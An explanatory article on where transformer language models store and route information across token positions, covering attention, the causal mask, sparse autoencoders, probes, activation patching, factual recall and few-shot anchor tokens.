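# Where transformers store information: anchor tokens, routing between positions, and reading activations by position

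## Tokens, positions and what "where" means inside a transformer

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and most current large language models are transformers that produce text one token at a time. Software splits text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token; a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Inside the network, each token has its own vector (a long list of numbers). Successive layers revise these vectors and can copy information from one to another, so partway through the computation, a fact about a word early in a prompt may be in the vector of a later comma or line break. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these vectors represent, have to choose which token's vector to examine. That choice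 is hard, partly because "where is the concept?" can mean several things.

### One prompt, 21 positions

Suppose someone types "The Space Needle is tall. Which city is it in?" into a chat program. Language models operate on a single line of tokens and have no built-in handling of speakers, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains, so the software adds control tokens to mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Google trains the chat versions of Gemma, its family of downloadable models, on text in one fixed format, which Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* sets out. In that format, and assuming that each ordinary word takes one token, the model receives this:

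| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the whole sequence |
| 2 | marker that opens a turn |
| 3 | "user" |
| 4 | newline |
| 5–10 | "The", "Space", "Needle", "is", "tall", full stop |
| 11–16 | "Which", "city", "is", "it", "in", question mark |
| 17 | marker that closes a turn |
| 18 | newline |
| 19 | marker that opens a turn |
| 20 | "model" |
| 21 | newline |

Nine of the 21 tokens come from the template rather than the user. The words "user" and "model" are role markers, which show whose turn it is. The tokens at positions 19 to 21 start the reply. Hugging Face warns that without them the model might continue the user's message, because a chat model is still trained to continue text.

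Many templates use "assistant" where Gemma uses "model", and templates can differ even within one family. The example chat for Gemma 3 in Google's *Gemma와의 채팅* has a newline between "model" and the reply. A sample prompt in Google's *Gemma 4 提示格式* uses different turn markers and ends at the word "model". The last token of the prompt can therefore be a newline in one model and a word in its successor.

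### The grid

The network begins by looking up a starting vector for each token. Each layer then makes two additions to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update is

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

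$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads. Each head takes a weighted sum over positions up to $i$, transforms it, and adds the result at $i$. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

The running total at one position is called its residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred this name to the older "embedding" because they believe that part of the vector at one token is often reserved for information about other tokens. The stream has plenty of room for this, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever a layer writes stays there until a later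 layer cancels it.

A transformer's activations can be pictured as a grid with one column per position and one row per layer. For the 21-token prompt, a 96-layer model such as GPT-3 fills 2,016 cells, plus a bottom row of starting vectors. "Position 7" means the whole column above "Needle", so a claim about where something is stored has to specify a layer as well as a position. Information moves up a column through the residual stream. It moves between columns only through attention, which is called routing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

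Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At position 21 in the example, this model would have only a newline to predict from, so it would make the same prediction after every prompt in this format. In a real model, any information about Seattle in the last column came from the columns to its left.

### What the causal mask rules out

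In the attention step, the sum for position $i$ runs only over positions up to $i$. This restriction is called the causal mask. Software implements it by giving every later position an attention score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero.

A column therefore depends only on the tokens at or before it. If we replaced the question with "Who designed it?", columns 1 to 10 would be identical at every layer. The vectors at "Needle" cannot reflect that the user wants a city, because that request comes later, but they may already contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle if the model retrieves facts about a landmark regardless of the question.

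The equations add a second restriction, since attention in layer $l$ reads vectors from layer $l-1$. The feed-forward network's output at "Needle" in layer 15 is therefore available to later positions only from layer 16 onwards. Information can travel only rightwards and upwards through the grid, and no later layer can read the vector that the top layer produces at "Needle".

The next token comes from one cell, the top of the last column. The model multiplies that vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item, as in the description of the standard architecture in *Failure by Interference* (2025):

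$$\text{logits} = x_{21}^{L}\, W_U$$

The logits are scores that the model converts into probabilities. The top of each of the other 20 columns also yields a prediction for the token that follows it, but generation doesn't use these predictions because those tokens are already in the text.

The earlier columns are not finished with, though. From each vector an attention head computes a key, which helps to set how much weight later positions give it, and a value, which is the content they copy. Appending a 22nd token leaves columns 1 to 21 unchanged, thanks to the mask, so a program can store their keys and values and compute only the new column. "Needle" thus stays directly readable for every token of the reply. If the reply begins "The landmark is in Seattle", all the model must produce at position 21 is "The". Nothing in the architecture requires the city to have reached the final newline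 by then. It could remain at "Needle", or at the question mark, until the step that calls for it. (Whether real models leave it there is a matter for experiment.)

### Features, sparse autoencoders, probes, steering and patching

There is no agreed definition of a *feature*. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a human-interpretable property of the input, and note an objection from the researcher Chris Olah that this leaves out properties people cannot interpret. Much of the field works on the assumption that a model represents a feature as a direction in its vector space, so the feature's strength at a given cell is roughly how far the vector there extends in that direction. Superposition is the further hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. This would explain why individual neurons often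 respond to several unrelated things.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to split a model's vectors into such directions. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an encoder turns a vector $h$ into a list of non-negative feature activations $z_f$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

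where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. The list is usually far longer than the vector, typically 16 to 128 times according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. People then name the features by looking at the text on which they are active. An SAE of this kind takes in one cell of the grid at a time. It gives a separate list for each of the 21 positions and has no view of the neighbouring ones, so if a landmark feature is active at a full stop, the full stop's own vector contains that direction.

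A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a model's vectors without changing the model. For example, they might collect thousands of prompts about landmarks in different cities, record the vector at one position and layer for each, and train a probe to predict the city. Because each prompt has a vector at every token position, they must first decide whether to give the probe the vector from one position or a combination of several, such as their mean (pooling). If the probe does well on prompts outside its training set, the property can be decoded from those vectors. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so careful researchers also train one on shuffled labels and compare the two probes' performance.

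*Steering* means changing the residual stream during a run to change what the model writes. Usually this is done by adding a vector, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $d$ may be an SAE feature's direction or the difference between the average vectors for two contrasting sets of prompts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead clamped a feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to a chosen value, sometimes several times the highest they had observed. The experimenter must also choose which positions to change, such as the entity's name, the template tokens after the question, or every token in the sequence.

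*Activation patching* replaces a vector in one run with the matching vector from another. Suppose the second prompt is "The Willis Tower is tall. Which city is it in?", which aligns with the first token for token but has the answer Chicago. A researcher runs both prompts and stores the vectors. She then reruns the Space Needle prompt, overwrites the vector at position 7, layer 10 with its Willis Tower counterpart, recomputes everything downstream, and compares the logits for "Chicago" and "Seattle". A shift towards Chicago is evidence that the vector at that position and layer carried information the model used, although a patched run can combine vectors that no real prompt would produce. Patching positions 1 to 5 has no effect here, because their tokens match and the mask blocks information from later positions, so their vectors are identical in the two runs.

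### Four meanings of "where"

In the simplest sense, a concept is located wherever the text mentions it. The Space Needle is at positions 6 and 7, and also at 14 if the pronoun counts. Seattle has no position because the text never mentions it. Anyone can find these positions by reading the text, and they carry no information about the model.

The second sense picks out the position where a feature is most active. This position depends on the layer and the particular SAE, and identifying it relies on the feature's label being right. High activation is also a poor guide to importance in some cases that researchers have checked. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento), then set active features to zero one by one to see which ones the answer depended on. Features for California and the Los Angeles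 Lakers were among the five with the largest effects, but ranked 97th and 70th by activation across the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it compares features with one another, not one feature across positions, but it shows that ranking features by activation can give very different results from ranking them by effect.

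"Where" can also mean the position where a property is decodable, and there are often several. Once "Needle" has appeared, a probe may be able to recover the city from any later column, so testing one column doesn't show whether the others would work. A successful probe also doesn't show what the model does with the information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight chat models on 80 yes/no questions set in fictional worlds where, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer supported by the stated evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers, which come from the top of that same column, were right on 35% to 52.5% of the questions.

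The fourth sense is the position where the information is causally used, so that changing it there changes the output as predicted. This is what most people mean when they say that a model stores something somewhere. Ding and Zhang's follow-up tests show that such a claim has to be more specific than "the answer is at the last token", which is consistent with all three of their results but doesn't predict any of them. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they took the direction that separated paired questions with opposite answers. Removing it from the last token's vector almost eliminated the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions in a pair, so the direction is involved in the computation. But changing only the amount of that direction barely affected the yes/no answers. Replacing the entire vector at layer 27 with one from a matched commonsense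 question corrected 57% of 42 answers that the model had got wrong.

Steering a model with a feature does not show that the model uses that feature either. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate four claims: that a feature tracks a concept, that editing it controls a behaviour, that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it. They tested a published SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds, at the last token of a name, to people and films the model knows nothing about. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual range made the model decline to answer. Setting it to values that occur on real prompts reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in declining.

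### Two working assumptions

Much interpretability work doesn't separate these senses because it relies on two shortcuts. The first is to assume that the last token holds everything relevant. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a study of how models divide composite tasks across layers, analyzes only the residual stream at the final position, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the last token as its example of where to place a probe. The assumption has a sound basis, since everything that affects the next token must reach the last column by the top layer. But this guarantee doesn't extend to lower layers, where the information may still be in other columns, or to tokens later in the reply.

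The other shortcut is to assume that the strongest activation marks the concept. Zhang and colleagues describe a family of methods based on the premise that elements with larger values often have greater influence on the computation. They recommend these methods only for a first screening, because a later layer can cancel a large activation. Templeton and colleagues used both shortcuts when they checked how many concepts their SAEs covered. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", recorded which features were active on the final token, and kept the five strongest. This is sensible when the phrase ends on the name. But in the Space Needle prompt, the final token is a newline 14 positions after the name, and the strongest activations in the sequence may belong to an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but holds very little content.

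## How attention copies information between positions

Each attention head that moves information between positions computes how much weight to give each earlier position and, separately, what information to take from it.

### One attention head

A head starts from the vectors that the previous layer left at each position. Three matrices, which the model learns in training, turn the vector at position $j$ into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, each with $d$ entries. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with the keys at every position up to $i$, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the standard formula for all positions at once. For a single position it is

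$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A fourth matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ stops them from growing with the dimension $d$ of the vectors. Very large scores would put almost all the weight on one position.

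In this invented example, a head with $d = 4$ updates position 21, the final newline of the Space Needle prompt. Its query there is (4, 0, 2, 0). In the value vectors, the first entry stands for Seattle, the second for Chicago and the third for height.

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, "Needle" | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.872 | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| 9, "tall" | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.016 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
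| each of the other 19 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.006 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

For "Needle" the dot product is 4×2 + 2×1 = 10, and dividing by √4 gives 5. The exponentials are 148.4 for "Needle", 2.7 for "tall" and 1 for each of the others. They add up to 170.1, so "Needle" gets 148.4/170.1 = 0.872 of the weight. The weighted sum is (2.62, 0, 0.03, 0). The newline's vector now contains a strong Seattle component, even though the prompt never mentions Seattle.

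If the prompt names the Willis Tower instead, and its key is the same because the key encodes only that a landmark's name ends here, the attention weights don't change. The value at position 7 is now (0, 3, 0, 0), however, so the newline receives (0, 2.62, 0.03, 0). A plot of this head's attention would look identical for the two prompts, so we can't tell from attention weights alone what a head copied, or whether it copied anything useful. In a layer where the model has not yet written the city at "Needle", the same weights would not copy the city to the newline.

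(Real heads work with directions in the vector space, not labelled entries, and their matrices can transform what they copy as well as move it.)

### Why training fills earlier positions

The token after "Needle" is "is", and knowing the city does little to predict it. Training can still push the model to compute the city there, because it minimises the loss (a measure of prediction error) summed over all positions, and the loss at a later position depends on earlier vectors through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by pretending that each position has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient that updates the shared weights is

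$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ so as to help a prediction further on. In the invented head, differentiating the weighted sum gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{21}}{\partial v_7} = 0.872\, \frac{\partial L_{21}}{\partial o_{21}}$$

If the reply in a training text begins with "Seattle", 87% of the gradient at the head's output passes back to the value at "Needle", and under 2% to the value at "tall". Training therefore pushes hardest for useful information in the values at positions that later tokens already read from.

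Wu and colleagues describe two possible accounts of how much these extra terms matter. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at a position because later positions will need it, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the *breadcrumbs* account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later, so storage is a by-product. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models with the $j > i$ terms removed. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training never adjusts what it computes there to help later ones.

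The first experiment used a synthetic task that requires pre-caching. Each position supplies a random number $x_n$, and the target is usually just $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can solve this if every position computes its own sine in layer 1 and later positions add up the sines in layer 2. Ordinary training produced this solution: after layer 1, a probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, even though the target there does not depend on it. This held even at $p = 0.01$, when roughly 90% of the sines are never needed. At that setting, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero.

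Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between normal and myopic training widened with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those runs started from normally trained checkpoints, so the myopic versions may have inherited some pre-cached features.

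Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories: 2.53 with normal training against 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the difference from the GPT-2 result may come from the method. Wu and colleagues let the loss at a later position train the matrices that compute keys and values from earlier vectors, while Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient off before it reaches those matrices, which handicaps a myopic model more. Even so, their myopic models learned simple syntax about as well as the normal ones, and probes for parts of speech worked equally well on both. The myopic models could not learn a toy task that needs two attention layers in sequence, one to mark each token that follows an "A" and another to find the marked tokens. If a mark never helps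 predict the next token at the position where it appears, only losses at later positions can teach the model to make it.

Rofin and colleagues point to weight sharing as a third source of stored information. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position will tend to appear at others where it has no use. A feature's presence at a token is therefore weak evidence that it serves a purpose there.

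Their tests on Gemma 2 2B examined look-ahead, where a probe can often predict several coming tokens from one vector. They removed SAE features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next token. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to look-ahead of up to five tokens than those that mattered mainly for the next one. So a probe that predicts a few tokens ahead may be reading breadcrumbs, information computed for the next token that also helps predict later ones. These tests don't address cases where a model chooses a rhyme a whole line in advance.

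### Recalling a fact

Earlier experiments on factual recall had identified a position where this kind of storage happens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each restoration recovered.

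Two regions of the grid stood out. One, as expected, was the last token of the prompt in the top layers. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers look up the subject's properties at its last token and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. To support this, they edited the weights of one feed-forward layer to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. But as Geva and colleagues note, other researchers later changed facts by editing weights elsewhere, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

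Restoring a vector shows where information is, but not when it moves. Geva and colleagues tested movement directly with *attention knockout*, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity over a window of neighbouring layers, so that one position cannot read another in those layers. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each. Stopping the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Stopping it from reading the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), in lower layers cut the probability by 35–45%.

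From this and further tests they described recall in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues converted GPT-J's vector for "Joe Montana" into vocabulary scores, the top items included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 items came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL reduced that share by about 88%, and cancelling attention outputs by less than 30%.
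2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position read the subject's vector and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

When attention extracts an answer, it does more than copy the most prominent content of the subject's vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the attention output at the last position ranked the model's eventual answer first in the vocabulary in at least one layer. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at that point. For 30.2% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices already map the subject to the answer, so the attention weights also hold some factual knowledge.

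### What later work changed

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) repeated the basic test on four newer models with activation patching. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", replacing the vector at "France" with the one for "Japan" changed the answer to "Tokyo" in 90–100% of cases in the early and middle layers. Patching the final token in those layers worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patching the country token worked 2–4% of the time, and patching the final token worked 88–97% of the time.

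The relation reached the final token 10 to 16 layers before the country did, depending on the model. Between those layers, the final token's vector appears to contain a relation with no subject attached. Agarwal took that vector from a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into the prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer in each model, 79–86% of such patches made the model apply the new relation to the original subject, which here produced "French". The model would have said "Japanese" if the vector had contained a finished answer. A probe on the last token at that depth could identify the kind of answer but miss the answer itself, even though the country is available a few positions earlier.

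The three-step account also assumes that a subject and a relation determine a single answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that depend on the date, using prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Attention knockout in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed that information about the year takes two routes. It moves to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the final position from the middle layers onwards. Their contributions add up, and the models use both routes for most prompts. Blocking attention from the relation words to the year made little difference.

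Niwa and colleagues patched the vector at the subject's last token from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another year. This raised the score of the player's club from the first year, lowered the score of his club from the second, and left the scores of his other clubs roughly unchanged. An average "2010" direction, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most a quarter of the effect. So by the middle layers, the vector at "Ronaldo" is closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to a general list of his clubs. All the prompts put the year before the name. If the year came after it, the causal mask would prevent the name's tokens from attending to the year, and only the direct route would remain.

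*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the two positions Meng and colleagues found in left-to-right models also appear in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Models differ more in which component has the larger effect. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers at the subject's last token had the larger effect. The attention result is less secure, because little changed when they froze those attention outputs in their corrupted state, and the effect reappeared only when they set the outputs to zero over five layers at a time.

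GPT-J has a similar burst of early attention at the same token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) attributes it to the model recognising the subject's name as a unit, and a follow-up test in the paper suggested that attention was not important to the recall itself. The Qwen result may partly reflect the same process, since a model has to combine the parts of a name before it can recall anything about the subject.

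### Assembling words at their last token

In "Space Needle", the token "Space" could also be the start of "Space Jam" or "Space Station" until the model reaches "Needle". This is why Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, think facts about a named thing gather at the end of its name. They add that this isn't a strict rule, since the first few tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" may be enough to identify it.

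Single words pose the same problem when the tokenizer splits them. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at a word's last token in Llama 2 7B and inserted it, as if it were a single input token, into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. This failed at every layer for 22.6% of words, so the model may never combine the tokens of some words into a single representation.

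The model assembles a word in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, more than a single-token word attends to the word before it. That attention then falls by up to 90%, and feed-forward layers supply a representation of the complete word. To check that these layers matter, Kaplan and colleagues split ordinary one-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and cancelled only the feed-forward outputs that resembled the full word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the last piece dropped from 85% to 18%. They also split country names in two and tested whether the model could name the capital. It was right 88% of the time with no outputs cancelled, 74% with random feed-forward outputs cancelled, and 41% with the outputs that matched the country's name cancelled.

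As the model forms a representation of a whole word, information about the word's individual tokens fades. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of multi-token words and names, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers. Other tokens, including "Star" in "Star Wars", did not show this drop. Later layers must have cancelled or obscured the tokens' identities, at least in the form that a linear probe can detect. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use this fading to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. Of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia text, 44.9% were multi-token words or names in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% were in Llama-3-8b. For both models, the method missed nearly all of the multi-token words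 and names in the text.

A model can spell a word that is split into several tokens because each token remains readable at its own position. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two sets of attention heads that copy earlier text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, which suits exact repetition. Concept induction heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy their meaning, which suits translation. A later position can therefore receive different information depending on which of a word's tokens it reads.

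### Letters: stored with the word or produced by the question

Counting letters is hard for this arrangement because it depends on details of the pieces that make up a word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The true answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored near chance.

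Probes did better, but their accuracy depended on where Datta and colleagues applied them. In Qwen2.5-3B, it exceeded 90% at individual tokens in the early layers, stayed above 80% at the word's last token, and fell below 80% at the prompt's last token. They interpret the decline as information being lost as it moves between positions. When they patched attention heads one at a time, they found weak effects scattered over many heads and layers, and no head that specialised in carrying letter counts. The last two layers then shifted probability away from the correct count, and Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, nearly always answered "1".

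However, the drop from 90% to 80% doesn't cleanly measure how much information was lost, because the probes had different tasks. At individual tokens they counted a letter within one piece, while at the other two positions they counted it in the whole word, which is harder. The probes could also have scored well partly by detecting word length, because Datta and colleagues balanced their words by count, and a word in which one letter occurs three times is usually long. They did not run a separate control task, on the grounds that no word appeared in both the training and the test data.

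Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (November 2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found this shortcut in their first counting task. Word length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, against 31% for always guessing the most common answer. Probes beat the best guess from superficial facts, such as a word's length and the set of letters in it, in only 2 of 16 models. After they redesigned the task to remove the shortcuts, probes beat that baseline in 14 of the 16 when the prompt included three worked examples. Letter counts therefore seem to be decodable, but an accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

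The study mainly tested whether a letter property found at the end of a prompt was already stored with the word or appears because the prompt asks for it. It probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that doesn't ask for the property, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and the last token of a prompt that does. The models came from seven families and ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

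In every model, the word's tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this signal was already in the starting vectors, before any attention, and it did not grow reliably with model size. Asking a question added a signal at the answer position, mostly in the second half of the network, and this signal did grow with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe for the last letter scored 26 points above the superficial baseline at the answer position and 31 points above it at the word. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the probe did better at the answer position, scoring 43 points above the baseline compared with 34 at the word. About 70% of the question's effect for the last letter depended on asking about the last letter specifically, and asking about another property of the word's spelling added little.

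In larger models, the answer position can contain more readable information than the word's own tokens did, so the decline that Datta and colleagues saw toward the end of the prompt need not mean that information was lost. Word length is the clearest example. Probes recovered it well at the answer position, but from the word's own tokens they did no better than from its set of letters, so the model seems to put it together at the answer position. The two studies conflict less on counting itself. In the redesigned counting tasks, the effect of the question did not grow significantly with model size, which fits Datta and colleagues' finding that their larger models failed in the same way as the smaller ones.

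Acharya and colleagues used only probes, so the late signal could come from combining a word's pieces, from a new computation, or from converting stored information into a form that is easier to read with a linear probe. Distinguishing these explanations would require intervening at the word and at the answer position, as in the work on factual recall.

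## Tokens that summarise the text before them

When a model assembles a name or a split word, it usually puts the result at the last token. It can also summarise a whole clause at a token with almost no meaning of its own, such as a comma. In the sentence "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the comma's starting vector contains nothing about John, but attention heads at the comma can read "John", "hates" and "parties" and add a combined result to the comma's residual stream. A head at a much later position can then copy John's attitude from the comma without reading those three words.

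The causal mask is probably part of the reason training leads models to store a clause's summary at the comma after it. The vector at "hates" cannot hold the whole clause, because it cannot depend on "parties", which comes later. The vector at "parties" could, but it also has to represent parties. The comma comes right after the clause and has little content of its own to interfere with the summary. The same few marks end clauses everywhere, so a head can learn one kind of key that works for all of them. These reasons are conjecture, since most experiments have tested whether models store summaries this way rather than why they do.

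### Labels and arrows in few-shot prompts

Some of the earliest evidence came from few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples before the real question. A prompt for classifying film reviews might give one review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:". *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that in early layers the model collects information from each example at the label word that follows it, and in later layers moves that information to the last token of the prompt.

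They began with a score for how much each attention link mattered to the output. For the link from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $l$, it multiplies each head's attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and adds up the heads:

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

In GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), the links from the example text to the label words scored high in early layers, and those from the label words to the last token dominated in later layers.

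Next they blocked the label words from attending to any earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the answers of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J considerably. Doing it in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. For one news item, the five most likely next words had been "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With attention blocked in the first five layers, they became a newline, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model was largely no longer predicting the kind of answer the prompt called for.

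Wang and colleagues tested the storage more directly with a compression experiment. They ran the examples through the model once and kept only the vectors at the label words and at template words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They then gave the model a new text to classify, with those vectors in place of the examples. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-J's accuracy was 56.8% with the full examples and 55.6% with the stored vectors. It scored 40.8% when given the same label and template words as plain text, without the examples. So the information the vectors held from the examples added about 15 points of accuracy. The result was weaker in GPT2-XL, which scored 51.9% with the full examples, 45.0% with the stored vectors and 38.8% with the plain words.

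The label words alone were not enough. Without the vectors at the template words, the model tended to continue with common words like "the". Other words in the examples were sometimes useful too. Wang and colleagues tried 20 random sets of them in place of the labels, and the best set preserved 52.3% of GPT-J's usual answers, although the average was only 31.5%. Both models were also poor at these tasks to begin with (GPT2-XL scored 61.3% on two-way sentiment), so there was little performance to preserve.

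Other few-shot prompts use a separator, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) tested whether one vector at the arrow could replace all the examples. They ran the examples with an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and saved the middle-layer vector at the last arrow. Then they inserted it at the arrow of the prompt "Corn →", which had no examples, so the model could get information about them only from the inserted vector.

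Across 18 simple tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, inserting the vector kept around 80–90% of the normal few-shot accuracy. Bare prompts without the vector reached 10–20%. The vector could also override examples still in the prompt. In one test, the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, but the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms, and the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

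Unlike the label words, the last arrow is the position where the model produces its answer, so information about the task has to reach the arrow's column eventually. The experiment shows that, by a middle layer, a single vector already contains most of what the model needs from the examples. All the tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks may not fit into one vector.

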